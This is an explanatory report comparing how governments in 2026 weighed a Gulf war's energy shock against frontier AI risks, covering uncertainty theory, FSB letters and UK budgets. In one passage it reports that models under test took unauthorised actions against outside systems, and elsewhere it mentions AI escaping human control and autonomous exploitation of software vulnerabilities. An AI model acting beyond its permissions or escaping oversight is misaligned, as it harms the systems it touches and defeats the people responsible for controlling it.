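# How policymakers weigh known geopolitical shocks against novel frontier technology risks

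## Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

Policymakers who prepare for disasters have to divide limited money and attention between very different kinds of danger. Some are geopolitical shocks, which are sudden disruptions caused by conflict or rivalry between states, such as wars, blockades and embargoes. Others come from new technology, lately above all from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In principle, an analyst can compare these threats by multiplying the probability of each event by the loss it would cause, adding up the results to get an expected loss for each threat, and ranking the threats. Past wars and oil shocks provide data for estimating the probabilities, but the misuse or failure of a frontier AI model often has no close precedent, and experts' estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of a thousand.

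A danger is a measurable risk when people know its possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities from data or a trusted model. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or even the possible outcomes. Finance officials faced a near example of each in one week of April 2026.

### The spring meetings of April 2026

When finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the US and Israel had been at war with Iran for about six weeks. The war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil and gas out of the Persian Gulf. The price of Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose by more than 60% from the start of the war to a peak in late April, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Quarterly Economic and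 Trade Report* (2026).

Officials had a routine for this, which Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, described in remarks the IMF released before the meetings. They establish what kind of shock it is, trace how it reaches the economy, estimate its size, and find policies to soften it. The war dominated the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), and governments returned to their existing crisis plans. The IMF's staff had prepared three scenarios. The Financial Express' *IMF, World Bank meetings show limits in mitigating shocks* (2026) reported that global growth in 2026 was 3.1% in the mildest scenario and 2.5% in a more adverse one, towards which the IMF thought the world was already drifting. A prolonged war could bring a recession. The IMF and World Bank pledged up to $150 billion in new financing for developing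 countries. In Bloomberg's *Lagarde Says Europe's Economy Has Slipped Below ECB Baseline* (2026), Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the euro zone was between the bank's baseline and its adverse scenario for the war.

Nobody had a comparable routine for Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of this model, which it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 40 companies received access to start repairing their own systems, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Officials worried most about the model's ability to string several vulnerabilities together on its own, at a scale no human team could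 match.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said at Columbia University that people might reasonably have seen events in the Gulf as the latest challenge, until news came that Anthropic's new model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He said central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). Lagarde thought Anthropic had behaved responsibly, but said that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", and that no governance framework existed for such things.

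Officials had no way to estimate the size of the problem. Bloomberg found officials in Washington asking whether the model could lead to mass theft from bank accounts, a stoppage of international payments, or a general loss of trust in banks. They also asked whether it resembled the threat from quantum computing, which regulators already study in detail, or required a new plan. They had few answers, partly because officials outside the US did not know how much access they would get. A European bank executive who had not yet tried the model told the Financial Times that it was obviously serious if the claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

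Press accounts disagree about which subject took up more of the week. The Irish Times reported that concern about Mythos dominated the discussions, while Bloomberg judged that the war did. A columnist in the Atlantic Council's *Inside the IMF-World Bank Spring Meetings as leaders grapple with war* (2026) thought ministers had "shock fatigue" and could not get to AI or debt because one crisis kept following another. The formal output is easier to interpret. In the closing statement published by the IMF (2026), the chair of its ministerial committee called the war a major new global shock, described its likely effects on fuel, fertiliser, food and financial conditions, and recommended temporary, targeted support. The statement lists AI, digital assets and financial firms other than banks as three sources of systemic risk to watch, meaning the danger that trouble in one firm, market or service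 spreads and disables the whole system. Mythos may have dominated informal conversation, but the forecasts and the money went to the war, and it is hard to see how it could have been otherwise when nobody could yet say what spending on Mythos would achieve.

### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The usual terms for this difference come from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not know this, generally because the case is so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to compare it with.

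Champagne bottles that burst in the cellar are an everyday example of risk. The share that bursts is nearly constant for any producer, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages or glass, and Knight observed that it hardly matters whether the share is large or small. Fire insurance groups the risks of people who own only one building, turning a loss that might ruin one owner into a predictable cost. Suppose that one building in 500 burns each year. An insurer with 10,000 buildings should expect 20 fires, and in about two years out of three the number will fall between 16 and 24. With a million buildings, it should expect 2,000 fires, and the typical swing shrinks to just over 2%, or about 45 fires.

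A risk can be measurable and still be very hard to insure. Insurers pool the risk of fires on the assumption that fires are independent of one another. A war in the Gulf raises fuel prices for every importing country in the same month, so a government could not pool that risk even if it knew the exact probability of war.

Knight illustrates uncertainty with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer makes an estimate from the available figures, but there is no set of similar decisions from which to calculate the chance that the estimate is wrong. According to Knight, people in this position form an estimate and then judge how far to trust it, and their actions depend as much on the second judgement as on the first.

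Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Nothing is entirely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough notion of similarity can always form a class of cases. One could count all factory extensions and see how many paid off, though Knight doubted that anyone would act on the answer. Statisticians now call this the reference class problem, and it came up in April 2026 with Mythos. The choice of class determines most of the answer, because an analyst who files Mythos under "cyberattacks on banks" has years of incidents to count, while one who files it under "autonomous tools that find unknown flaws in all major software" has almost none.

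Deep uncertainty, a later term, covers disagreement as well as ignorance. For example, a patient with a rare illness might have three doctors who each suspect a different cause. Each doctor can estimate the odds that a treatment will work, but the estimates rest on different theories of the disease, and the patient has no neutral way to choose between them.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, replaced Knight's pair of terms with "resolvable" and "radical" uncertainty. People can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or represent it with a known probability distribution, as in roulette. Under radical uncertainty, people understand too little about what drives events to know probabilities or make forecasts, and often they cannot list the possible outcomes. A school-leaver in 1980 who wrote down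 every job she might hold at fifty could not have included managing a company's social media accounts, let alone given it a probability.

Kay and King took COVID-19 as a classic case because people knew that pandemics were likely, but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. The example suits their argument about probabilities better than the one about lists, since planners could and did list "a pandemic" as a possible outcome. They could not specify which virus would cause it, or where and when it would emerge. Much official planning deals with such intermediate cases, in which planners know the type of event but not its details.

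John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, had also treated uncertainty as a scale. In his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for the price of copper in twenty years' time: "We simply do not know." Yet because people have to act, he wrote, they behave as if they had added up all the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its proper probability.

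### The case for putting a number on everything

A rival school holds that the calculation Keynes described is legitimate. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote its founding essay, *Truth and probability*, in 1926 (Ramsey, 1931). He proposed to measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet, and showed that the ordinary laws of probability follow from a few rules of consistent choice.

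Someone whose beliefs break those laws can be made to lose money. Suppose an official believes there is a 60% chance that a strait will reopen by June and a 60% chance that it will not. She would pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the strait reopens, and the same for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays shut. A dealer who sells her both at that price collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever happens. To be safe from such a dealer, she must hold beliefs that add up to 100%, as probabilities do. Bruno de Finetti reached the same position independently in Italy, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage built it into a general theory of choice, in which a consistent person chooses the action with the best average result, weighting each outcome by his or her own probability for it.

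On this view, Knight's boundary disappears. An official with no statistics on Mythos still prefers some bets about it to others, and those preferences imply a probability. The argument is strong in budgeting. Suppose a protection costs $1 billion a year and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. A ministry that judges only by average cost and turns the protection down acts as though the yearly probability of the loss were below one in a thousand, whether or not anyone has written that figure down. It seems better to write it down so that colleagues can challenge it. Knight partly conceded the point, accepting that someone who faces a single case and treats it in isolation will behave the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable.

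Kay and King replied that the numbers give spurious precision. That is a fair complaint about how officials use them, but a forecaster can meet it by giving a range. Disagreement between forecasters is harder to deal with. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled collapse of the payment system at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, with a loss of $1 trillion in either case. The expected loss is $10 billion a year for the first expert and $10 million for the second. Both experts may be consistent, which is all the theory requires. Ramsey separated this logic of consistency from the larger question of which beliefs are true. Keynes had earlier claimed that a given body of evidence makes one degree of belief objectively right, so anyone with the same evidence who held a different one would be mistaken. Ramsey disputed this claim, and without it a minister has no standard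 for judging that either expert has misread the evidence.

Averaging the experts' two probabilities does not settle the question, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean gives an expected loss of about $5 billion a year. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease alike, gives about $316 million, roughly a sixteenth as much. Both formulas are respectable, and the experts' figures provide no basis for choosing between them.

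Followers of Savage also answer that shared evidence will bring the experts together as each revises her beliefs. This works for frequent events, but for rare ones it is too slow to help with a budget. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 100, ten quiet years would still happen about 90% of the time, so a quiet decade gives the pessimist almost no reason to change her mind. It would take roughly 300 quiet years for the evidence to favour the optimist by twenty to one. Other kinds of evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, may change opinions sooner, but the experts then need to agree on how a test result bears on the chance of a collapse, which is often what they dispute. Subjective probability is thus a good way for one person to discipline her thinking, but a committee whose experts disagree cannot use it to decide whose probability to adopt, and needs some other rule for choosing.

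### Placing a particular threat

Geopolitical dangers can be as hard to measure as technological ones. Keynes listed both the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention among the matters for which no probability could be calculated.

A sharp fall in AI companies' share prices is a fairly measurable technology risk. Records of market booms and crashes go back more than a century and include the collapse of internet shares after March 2000, when the Nasdaq lost over three-quarters of its value. Analysts can estimate how a fall of a given size would affect household wealth, spending and tax revenue, though they have a poor record of predicting when one will happen. Regfollower's summary of the IMF's fiscal findings listed an AI share-price correction alongside a prolonged war in the Middle East among the risks to public debt.

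War between nuclear powers is a geopolitical risk that is also deeply uncertain. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since August 1945, when only the US had them. Nuclear-armed states have since fought limited clashes, including those between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999, but none led to a nuclear exchange. How reassuring this record is depends on how deterrence works, and experts disagree about that. No one can confidently list the effects a nuclear war would have on food, trade and government either.

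A single event can also involve both measurable risk and deep uncertainty. The ECB has long experience of how higher oil prices feed into inflation, and it raised interest rates on 11 June 2026. Ten days later, Iran and the US agreed to a 60-day ceasefire. In the ECB's *Interview with Les Échos* (2026), Lagarde was confident that the decision still looked right after the ceasefire. But no inflation model could have predicted the ceasefire's date. Even on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Mine-Strike Reports Deepen Strait of Hormuz Shipping Fears* (2026), unverified accounts of tankers striking mines cast doubt on the assumption that Gulf oil flows had recovered.

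Asking the same four questions about each threat is therefore more useful than sorting threats by subject. Is there a record of similar events? Is there a model that experts trust? Can anyone list the possible outcomes? Do experts agree? The table gives rough answers as of April 2026, with building fires for comparison.

| Threat | Record? | Trusted model? | Outcomes listed? | Experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
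| Building fires in a large city | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy shock from a Gulf war | Yes, but none this large | For prices and growth, not for the war's length | Mostly | On direction, less on size |
| Sharp fall in AI share prices | Yes | For losses, not for timing | Mostly | That it could happen, not when |
| AI-led attack on the banking system | Only of ordinary cyberattacks | No | In part | No |
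| War between nuclear powers | Only of limited clashes | No | In part | No |

The main difficulty with the record is deciding which past events count as similar. In April there were no losses from Mythos to count. The OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, described the episode as one of plausible future harm. But François-Louis Michaud, head of the European Banking Authority, pointed out that European regulators had worked on cyber threats to banks for years and were "not starting from scratch". Both descriptions were accurate. The older record gives some idea of what a successful attack costs, but very little idea of how many attacks a tool like Mythos would make possible.

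Both disagreement and agreement among experts need careful interpretation. Shortly before the meetings, Georgieva said that the world lacked the ability to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks, in an interview covered by The Star's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). Less than two weeks later, a group convened by the Bank of England discussed Mythos and declared the country's financial industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because one concerned the whole world and the other a single well-supervised sector, and an industry group has reasons to sound calm. Consensus can also mislead. Until about a week before the meetings, most policymakers had expected to spend them on the Middle East, private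 credit and government debt, and had missed what became one of the week's main subjects.

A threat may also move between measurable risk and deep uncertainty. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said during the meetings that AI tools for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities had advanced much faster than many people expected. Each bank that tests such a model adds evidence, so the answers in the fourth row of the table could change within months, while those in the fifth have barely changed in decades.

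### Who does the weighing

No single office weighs geopolitical shocks against technology risks. Finance ministries decide on taxes, subsidies, guarantees and other ministries' budgets, and they usually pay when a disaster exceeds what insurers will cover. On 14 April Canada's finance ministry had a briefing on the war ready for its minister, François-Philippe Champagne. The *Question Period Note* (Department of Finance Canada, 2026) set out the IMF's growth forecast, which assumed that disruption would start to fade from mid-year. The next day Champagne told Bloomberg that Mythos, which had come to him without such a forecast, "requires our full attention" and that he wanted to raise it with his counterparts.

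Central banks keep prices stable, and many also supervise commercial banks and run the systems banks use to pay one another. They can respond to an energy shock by raising or holding interest rates. Interest rates cannot fix a software flaw, so central banks had to rely on their supervisory powers and on whatever information Anthropic and the US authorities chose to share to respond to Mythos.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies to look for weaknesses that cross borders. It can warn and coordinate, but it cannot compel its members. Bloomberg reported that it has mostly played a minor role on cyber risk because some members do not want to discuss their defences openly in a group that includes China. Smaller groups now largely handle the subject, such as the Group of Seven industrial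 economies, whose finance chiefs discussed an international framework for AI that week without agreeing on how to create one. Bailey asked when it is best to write rules, since regulators who move too early may miss the target or distort the technology, while those who move too late may find that things are out of control.

Civil-contingency staffs plan for all kinds of emergencies, from floods to power cuts, and in many countries they keep the risk register, the government's list of serious threats. They care more about whether hospitals, fuel depots and payment systems will keep working than about what caused a failure. Security staffs in defence ministries and intelligence agencies study what hostile states and criminals intend to do and can do. In the case of Mythos, they probably knew more than the finance officials about who might use such a tool, but much of what they know is secret,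 and a finance ministry may have to set a budget without seeing it.

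## Where official attention and money went in 2026

No single office weighs wars against AI, so governments rarely publish a ranking of the two. Outsiders have to infer one from what is fairly easy to observe about each danger: how high it is on the agenda of meetings and speeches, how many people work on it, how much money it receives, and what the law lets officials do about it.

These measures change at different speeds. A prime minister can move a subject to the top of the agenda in an afternoon, but funding usually changes only with the next budget, specialists take months to recruit, and new legal powers need an act of parliament. A danger that has just become prominent will tend to rank high on the agenda before it has much money, staff or legal power behind it, so an audit based only on speeches will overstate its priority.

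### The Financial Stability Board's agenda

The FSB chair's letters are a convenient measure of the official agenda because Bailey writes several times a year to the same readers, the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Comparing the letters shows which risks come first, how much space each gets, and which come with a request for action.

When the FSB's members met in London on 1 June, they began with weaknesses that predated both the war and Mythos, such as high asset prices, government debt and private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-bank firms). Their meeting statement (Financial Stability Board, 2026) then gave roughly equal attention to two new developments. It had three sentences on the conflict in the Middle East, covering commodity markets, inflation and bond yields, followed by two on frontier AI, including a warning that rushed software repairs could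 cause problems of their own.

Bailey's next letter, dated 28 August, seemed to change the order. He wrote that, for the financial system, "the most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier ..." (quoted in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, took this to mean that AI-driven cyber risk now ranked above every other danger to global finance.

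In the Financial Stability Board's press release (2026), the phrase probably means only that, of all the harms frontier AI models might cause, cyberattacks are the one finance should worry about soonest. It appears in a paragraph about what such models can do, after passages on war, inflation and overvalued markets. A law-firm summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026) also puts economic conditions and the shock from the conflict first.

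Even so, official attention to AI had grown. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* noted that Bailey's previous two letters had concentrated on the Middle East conflict and private credit rather than AI. The press release opens with three summary points, two of them about frontier AI and none about the war. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack, but the release contains no request about the war. This may only reflect the FSB's role, since a committee of financial regulators has no power to reopen a strait but can tell banks to test their backups.

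Bailey wrote again on 12 October, before a meeting in Bangkok. His letter highlighted volatile government bond markets, private credit and AI, in that order, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). The list does not mention the war, but the bond market volatility probably reflects some of its effects, which a count of references to the Middle East would miss. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) linked the conflict to a rise in borrowing costs across the Group of Seven, to levels at or near their highest for decades.

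Counting mentions of AI, by contrast, can overstate concern about its risks. The main AI document that the FSB delivered in October was guidance for financial firms on adopting the technology responsibly. The US, which held the G20 presidency, had asked for it, and members were already discussing it in June. AI was therefore on the agenda partly because of a plan to use more of it.

### Agenda, staff and powers in the UK

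The UK government published enough in the autumn of 2026 for an outsider to apply all four measures. AI rose quickly up its agenda. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That day he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027.

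In the week before, a cyberattack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The same week, the directors of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had sent Burnham a letter dated 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) raised concerns about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

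The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A matching headcount for the energy shock would be hard to compile, because the people who deal with it are spread across the Treasury, the energy department, the regulator Ofgem, the Foreign Office and elsewhere, and most have other duties. The institute's figure is still useful, because the number of specialists limits what the government can do next month, however much money it finds.

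Narayan's statement on 12 October described one measure that was already working and several at an earlier stage. In two pilot programmes, government security staff had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. The government was still "developing" plans for incidents in which AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) cause serious harm. It was "considering" how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance by having organisations report near misses, and would "explore" how British hardware expertise could help outsiders check AI companies' claims.

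Legal powers lagged furthest behind. The institute tests models before release because companies agree to it. In May, an MP complained about this reliance on voluntary commitments. A minister replied that regulations already covered AI at the point of use and that a new act allowed the government to regulate more chatbots, according to an exchange published by Westminster Brief. Neither power would require a company to hand over an unreleased model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in the Commons in September over a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A month later, Narayan said the government had been working with the companies and the US to "retain access", and that testing of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way.

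The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres and IT contractors under security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). But after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers proposed an amendment that commits them only to review whether the rules should also cover government services.

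The Treasury already had the powers it needed to act on energy. In a single Budget on 28 October, it extended cuts in VAT on electricity and a 5p cut in fuel duty, announced a payment to households, and raised a surcharge on banks' profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months to help pay for these measures.

### Comparing the money

The payment to households will cost £2.6 billion. From January 2027, up to 20 million households in England will each receive £100 in their bank accounts. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will get a share of the money.

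The same Budget included protections against AI-related threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced most of them four days early. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported two more, a £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. The table compares these figures with the main costs of the war and the defence budget.

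| UK item | Amount | Problem in comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| Household Energy Payment | £2.6 billion | Relief for damage that has already happened |
| Extra interest on government debt | About £14 billion a year | A cost of the shock, which nobody chose |
| Ministry of Defence | More than £60 billion a year | Covers every military threat, and mostly predates the war |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | An addition to an existing budget |
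| AI-related cyber defence, four items | £194 million | Also protects against ordinary hackers |
| AI biosecurity | £165 million | Partly useful against natural outbreaks |

The three AI items total £479 million, and the household payment alone is more than five times as large. The gap in yearly spending is probably wider, because the payment covers one winter, whereas laboratories and security units take years to build. If the AI money were spread over three years, it would come to about £160 million a year, and the household payment would be about 16 times that.

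The quoted totals are less reliable than the individual items. Koopman's headline figure of more than £700 million for AI includes investment in British technology firms. The Prime Minister's Office described £500 million for testing and cyber defence on top of £200 million from the last spending review, which also adds up to £700 million but covers different things. Its description of the £500 million did not mention biosecurity, although the individual items come close to that sum only if biosecurity is included. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister cited a larger figure, £1.6 billion, in the House of Lords. That money pays for stakes in UK AI firms and a hardware plan, which is industrial policy, and counting it as protection would more than quadruple the apparent effort.

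A more basic problem is that the two sets of figures cover spending with different purposes. The energy payment compensates people for a shock in progress and does nothing to make the next closure of Hormuz less harmful, while nearly all the AI money is for preparation. It would be fairer to compare the AI money with the government's spending on reducing the country's dependence on imported gas, such as contracts that fix the price paid to renewable generators, but much of that cost falls on energy bills and would exist for climate reasons anyway.

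The US is harder to audit in this way. On 14 September President Donald Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Twenty days later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The announcement moved AI well up the agenda, but a task force changes little else until it has staff, a budget and authority over other agencies. Congress had authorised about $900 billion for national defence in the 2026 fiscal year, but that figure includes work on AI, so it cannot be used to compare spending on geopolitical risks with spending on AI.

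The US had much stronger legal powers over AI than the UK, because the leading American developers are subject to US law. Manthorpe said the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model, had caused a panic among AI thinkers in other countries. The US government could therefore act directly on a frontier model while spending almost nothing, a power that budgets alone would not show.

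### Why attention follows visible events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is John Kingdon's study of how subjects get onto the government's agenda. Over four years, he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. Policy changes when someone joins the three, often during a short "window" that a crisis or a change of government opens. He thought crises and disasters, which he called focusing events, seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves. Usually they strengthen a worry that people already have, or come soon after similar events.

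Thomas Birkland made the idea more precise in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He also found that what follows an event depends on who is ready to use it. Earthquakes led to more discussion of how to reduce future damage than hurricanes did, because earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals to put to Congress and hurricanes had much less of one.

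A habit of individual judgement has the same effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of English words than as the first. For most of the letters, 105 people thought the first position was more common, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. People can similarly recall queues at petrol stations easily, but they can only imagine an AI-led collapse of the payment system because it has never happened.

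The events of 2026 fit these theories only in part. Frontier AI reached the FSB's agenda in June, before it had caused any large loss. Martin noted that when Bailey wrote in August, nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the software flaws that companies were disclosing in growing numbers. The announcement of Mythos can still fit Birkland's definition, since it was sudden and suggested greater harm to come. Smaller incidents also occurred over the summer, when models under test at three AI companies and the UK's institute took unauthorised actions against outside systems. But the UK government announced its AI measures on 12 October and its funding later that month, weeks before the attack on the DWP. Repeated warnings from experts had evidently already done much to prompt the government to act.

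The attack had a clearer effect on what the government did next. Burnham ordered an investigation into its cause, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. Ministers attached their amendment to a bill that was already before the House of Lords, which illustrates Kingdon's point that solutions often exist before the problem they are used to address. The attack also gave force to the institute's letter, but the letter was mainly about AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control. An attack on a benefits department, even an AI-assisted one, is little evidence of how likely that is. The Prime Minister's Office said that investigators had not finished their work, and that Burnham had based his suggestion that AI tools enabled the attack on its speed and nature.

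### What voters reward

Elected politicians have a further reason to favour visible shocks. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data from more than 3,000 counties on election results, disaster damage, and federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money, after allowing for disaster damage.

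Healy and Malhotra found that the incumbent president's party did better where disaster relief spending was higher, but that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $195 million on preparedness.

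The evidence on voting is stronger than the evidence for the $15 saving. Counties that apply for preparedness grants may be better run in other ways, so some of the saving might have happened without the grants. The study also covers only American voters and natural disasters. Natural disasters recur often enough for researchers to measure what preparation achieves, but nobody can yet calculate a similar return for spending on AI security.

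Voters do not have to be foolish to behave like this, because relief is easier to recognise than prevention. People who receive a relief cheque know that the government has done something, but when they see a new flood barrier and no flood, they cannot tell whether the barrier was a wise precaution or a favour to a building firm. Protection against AI misuse is harder still to judge, since the public cannot see it and its success looks the same as a threat that was never serious. The £100 energy payment, by contrast, will arrive in people's bank accounts in midwinter. The incentive to fund visible help evidently does not decide everything, since the same Budget included £479 million for protections that few voters will notice, but it is a reason to expect that sum to be too small.

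### Is it reasonable to favour the known shock?

A finance minister could reply that this pattern is sensible because the damage from the war is certain and people are suffering it now. Writing for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, Hall-Strutt (2026) reported in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* that energy prices had pushed up inflation and lowered real incomes, and would reduce growth in 2027. No forecaster could produce a comparable account for frontier AI. The government also knows how to cut a tax or send a payment, and would know within months whether the money had arrived. Cabinet time is limited too, and discussing a danger the cabinet cannot affect would waste it.

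Present damage justifies helping people, but it does not settle how much to spend. Budget decisions are usually about where to put the next £100 million. Taking that sum from the Household Energy Payment would reduce each £100 payment to about £96, while giving it to the AI Security Institute would nearly double the institute's increase. Most households would hardly notice the missing £4. It is less clear that the institute could use the money well, because it also needs specialists, who are hard to hire, and access to models, which AI companies control. The best argument against moving the £100 million is therefore that the institute's main shortage may not have been money.

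The claim that no tools exist was largely true at the spring meetings in April, but by October it was out of date for cyber risk. The British government's own pilots had found and addressed more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities within months (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), though the count does not show how many an attacker could have used. The government was also urgently extending a programme of its own, which makes it hard to argue that nobody knew what to buy.

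The minister's argument remains stronger for the loss of human control over AI. The institute's own directors said that current safety techniques had significant limitations, so a ministry had no proven protection to buy in bulk. At that stage, a government can instead fund research, testing and people who understand the problem.

Some official attention achieved little. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. A second account would help a household whose own bank went offline, but not if the attack hit a payment system that all the banks share. The FSB called on governments in August to make the release of models safer, but could say of its own role only that it was looking at what steps it could take within its mandate.

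Waiting for a usable response before paying attention to a risk is a poor rule, because developing the response requires attention. The AI Security Institute dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he announced the institute that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). There had been no AI-led attack to justify it. Because the institute was set up early, a minister could tell the Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested both Mythos and Fable before their release.

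## Estimating shocks that have a historical record

Officials can estimate the cost of a war more easily than the cost of an AI disaster, because economists have data on more than a century of wars, embargoes and market crashes, and standard tools for turning those data into forecasts. When Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute, nobody could show him figures for what an AI disaster would cost. In 2026, economists used these tools to produce usable estimates within weeks of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The tools were much less help before the war, because two exercises that could have applied them to a full closure did not include that scenario.

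### Counting newspaper articles

To estimate how geopolitical tension affects an economy, economists first have to measure the tension. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, do this by counting newspaper articles. Their program searches ten newspapers (six American, three British and one Canadian) for articles that pair a topic word, such as "war" or "terrorism", with a word suggesting a threat, such as "fear" or "risk", or an act, such as "began" or "attack". The paired words must usually be no more than two words apart. The program ignores articles containing words such as "movie", "anniversary" or "obituary", because those articles tend to be about past or fictional wars.

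The monthly geopolitical risk index is the share of that month's articles that pass this test, scaled so that the average from 1985 to 2019 is 100, so a month with twice the average share scores 200. The highest readings in that period came during the Gulf War of 1991, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. To check the index, people read and classified more than 7,000 articles. A yearly index built from their judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with the automatic one, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together.

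The index measures what editors think is worth printing, which may differ from the underlying danger. Its average level rose after September 2001, and Caldara and Iacoviello accept that this could reflect either more danger or more fear. It also reflects a largely American view because of the newspapers it draws on. Bondarenko, Kang and colleagues (2025) therefore built an index for the euro area from local European newspapers. They found that unexpected rises in this index reduce output and raise inflation in the euro area.

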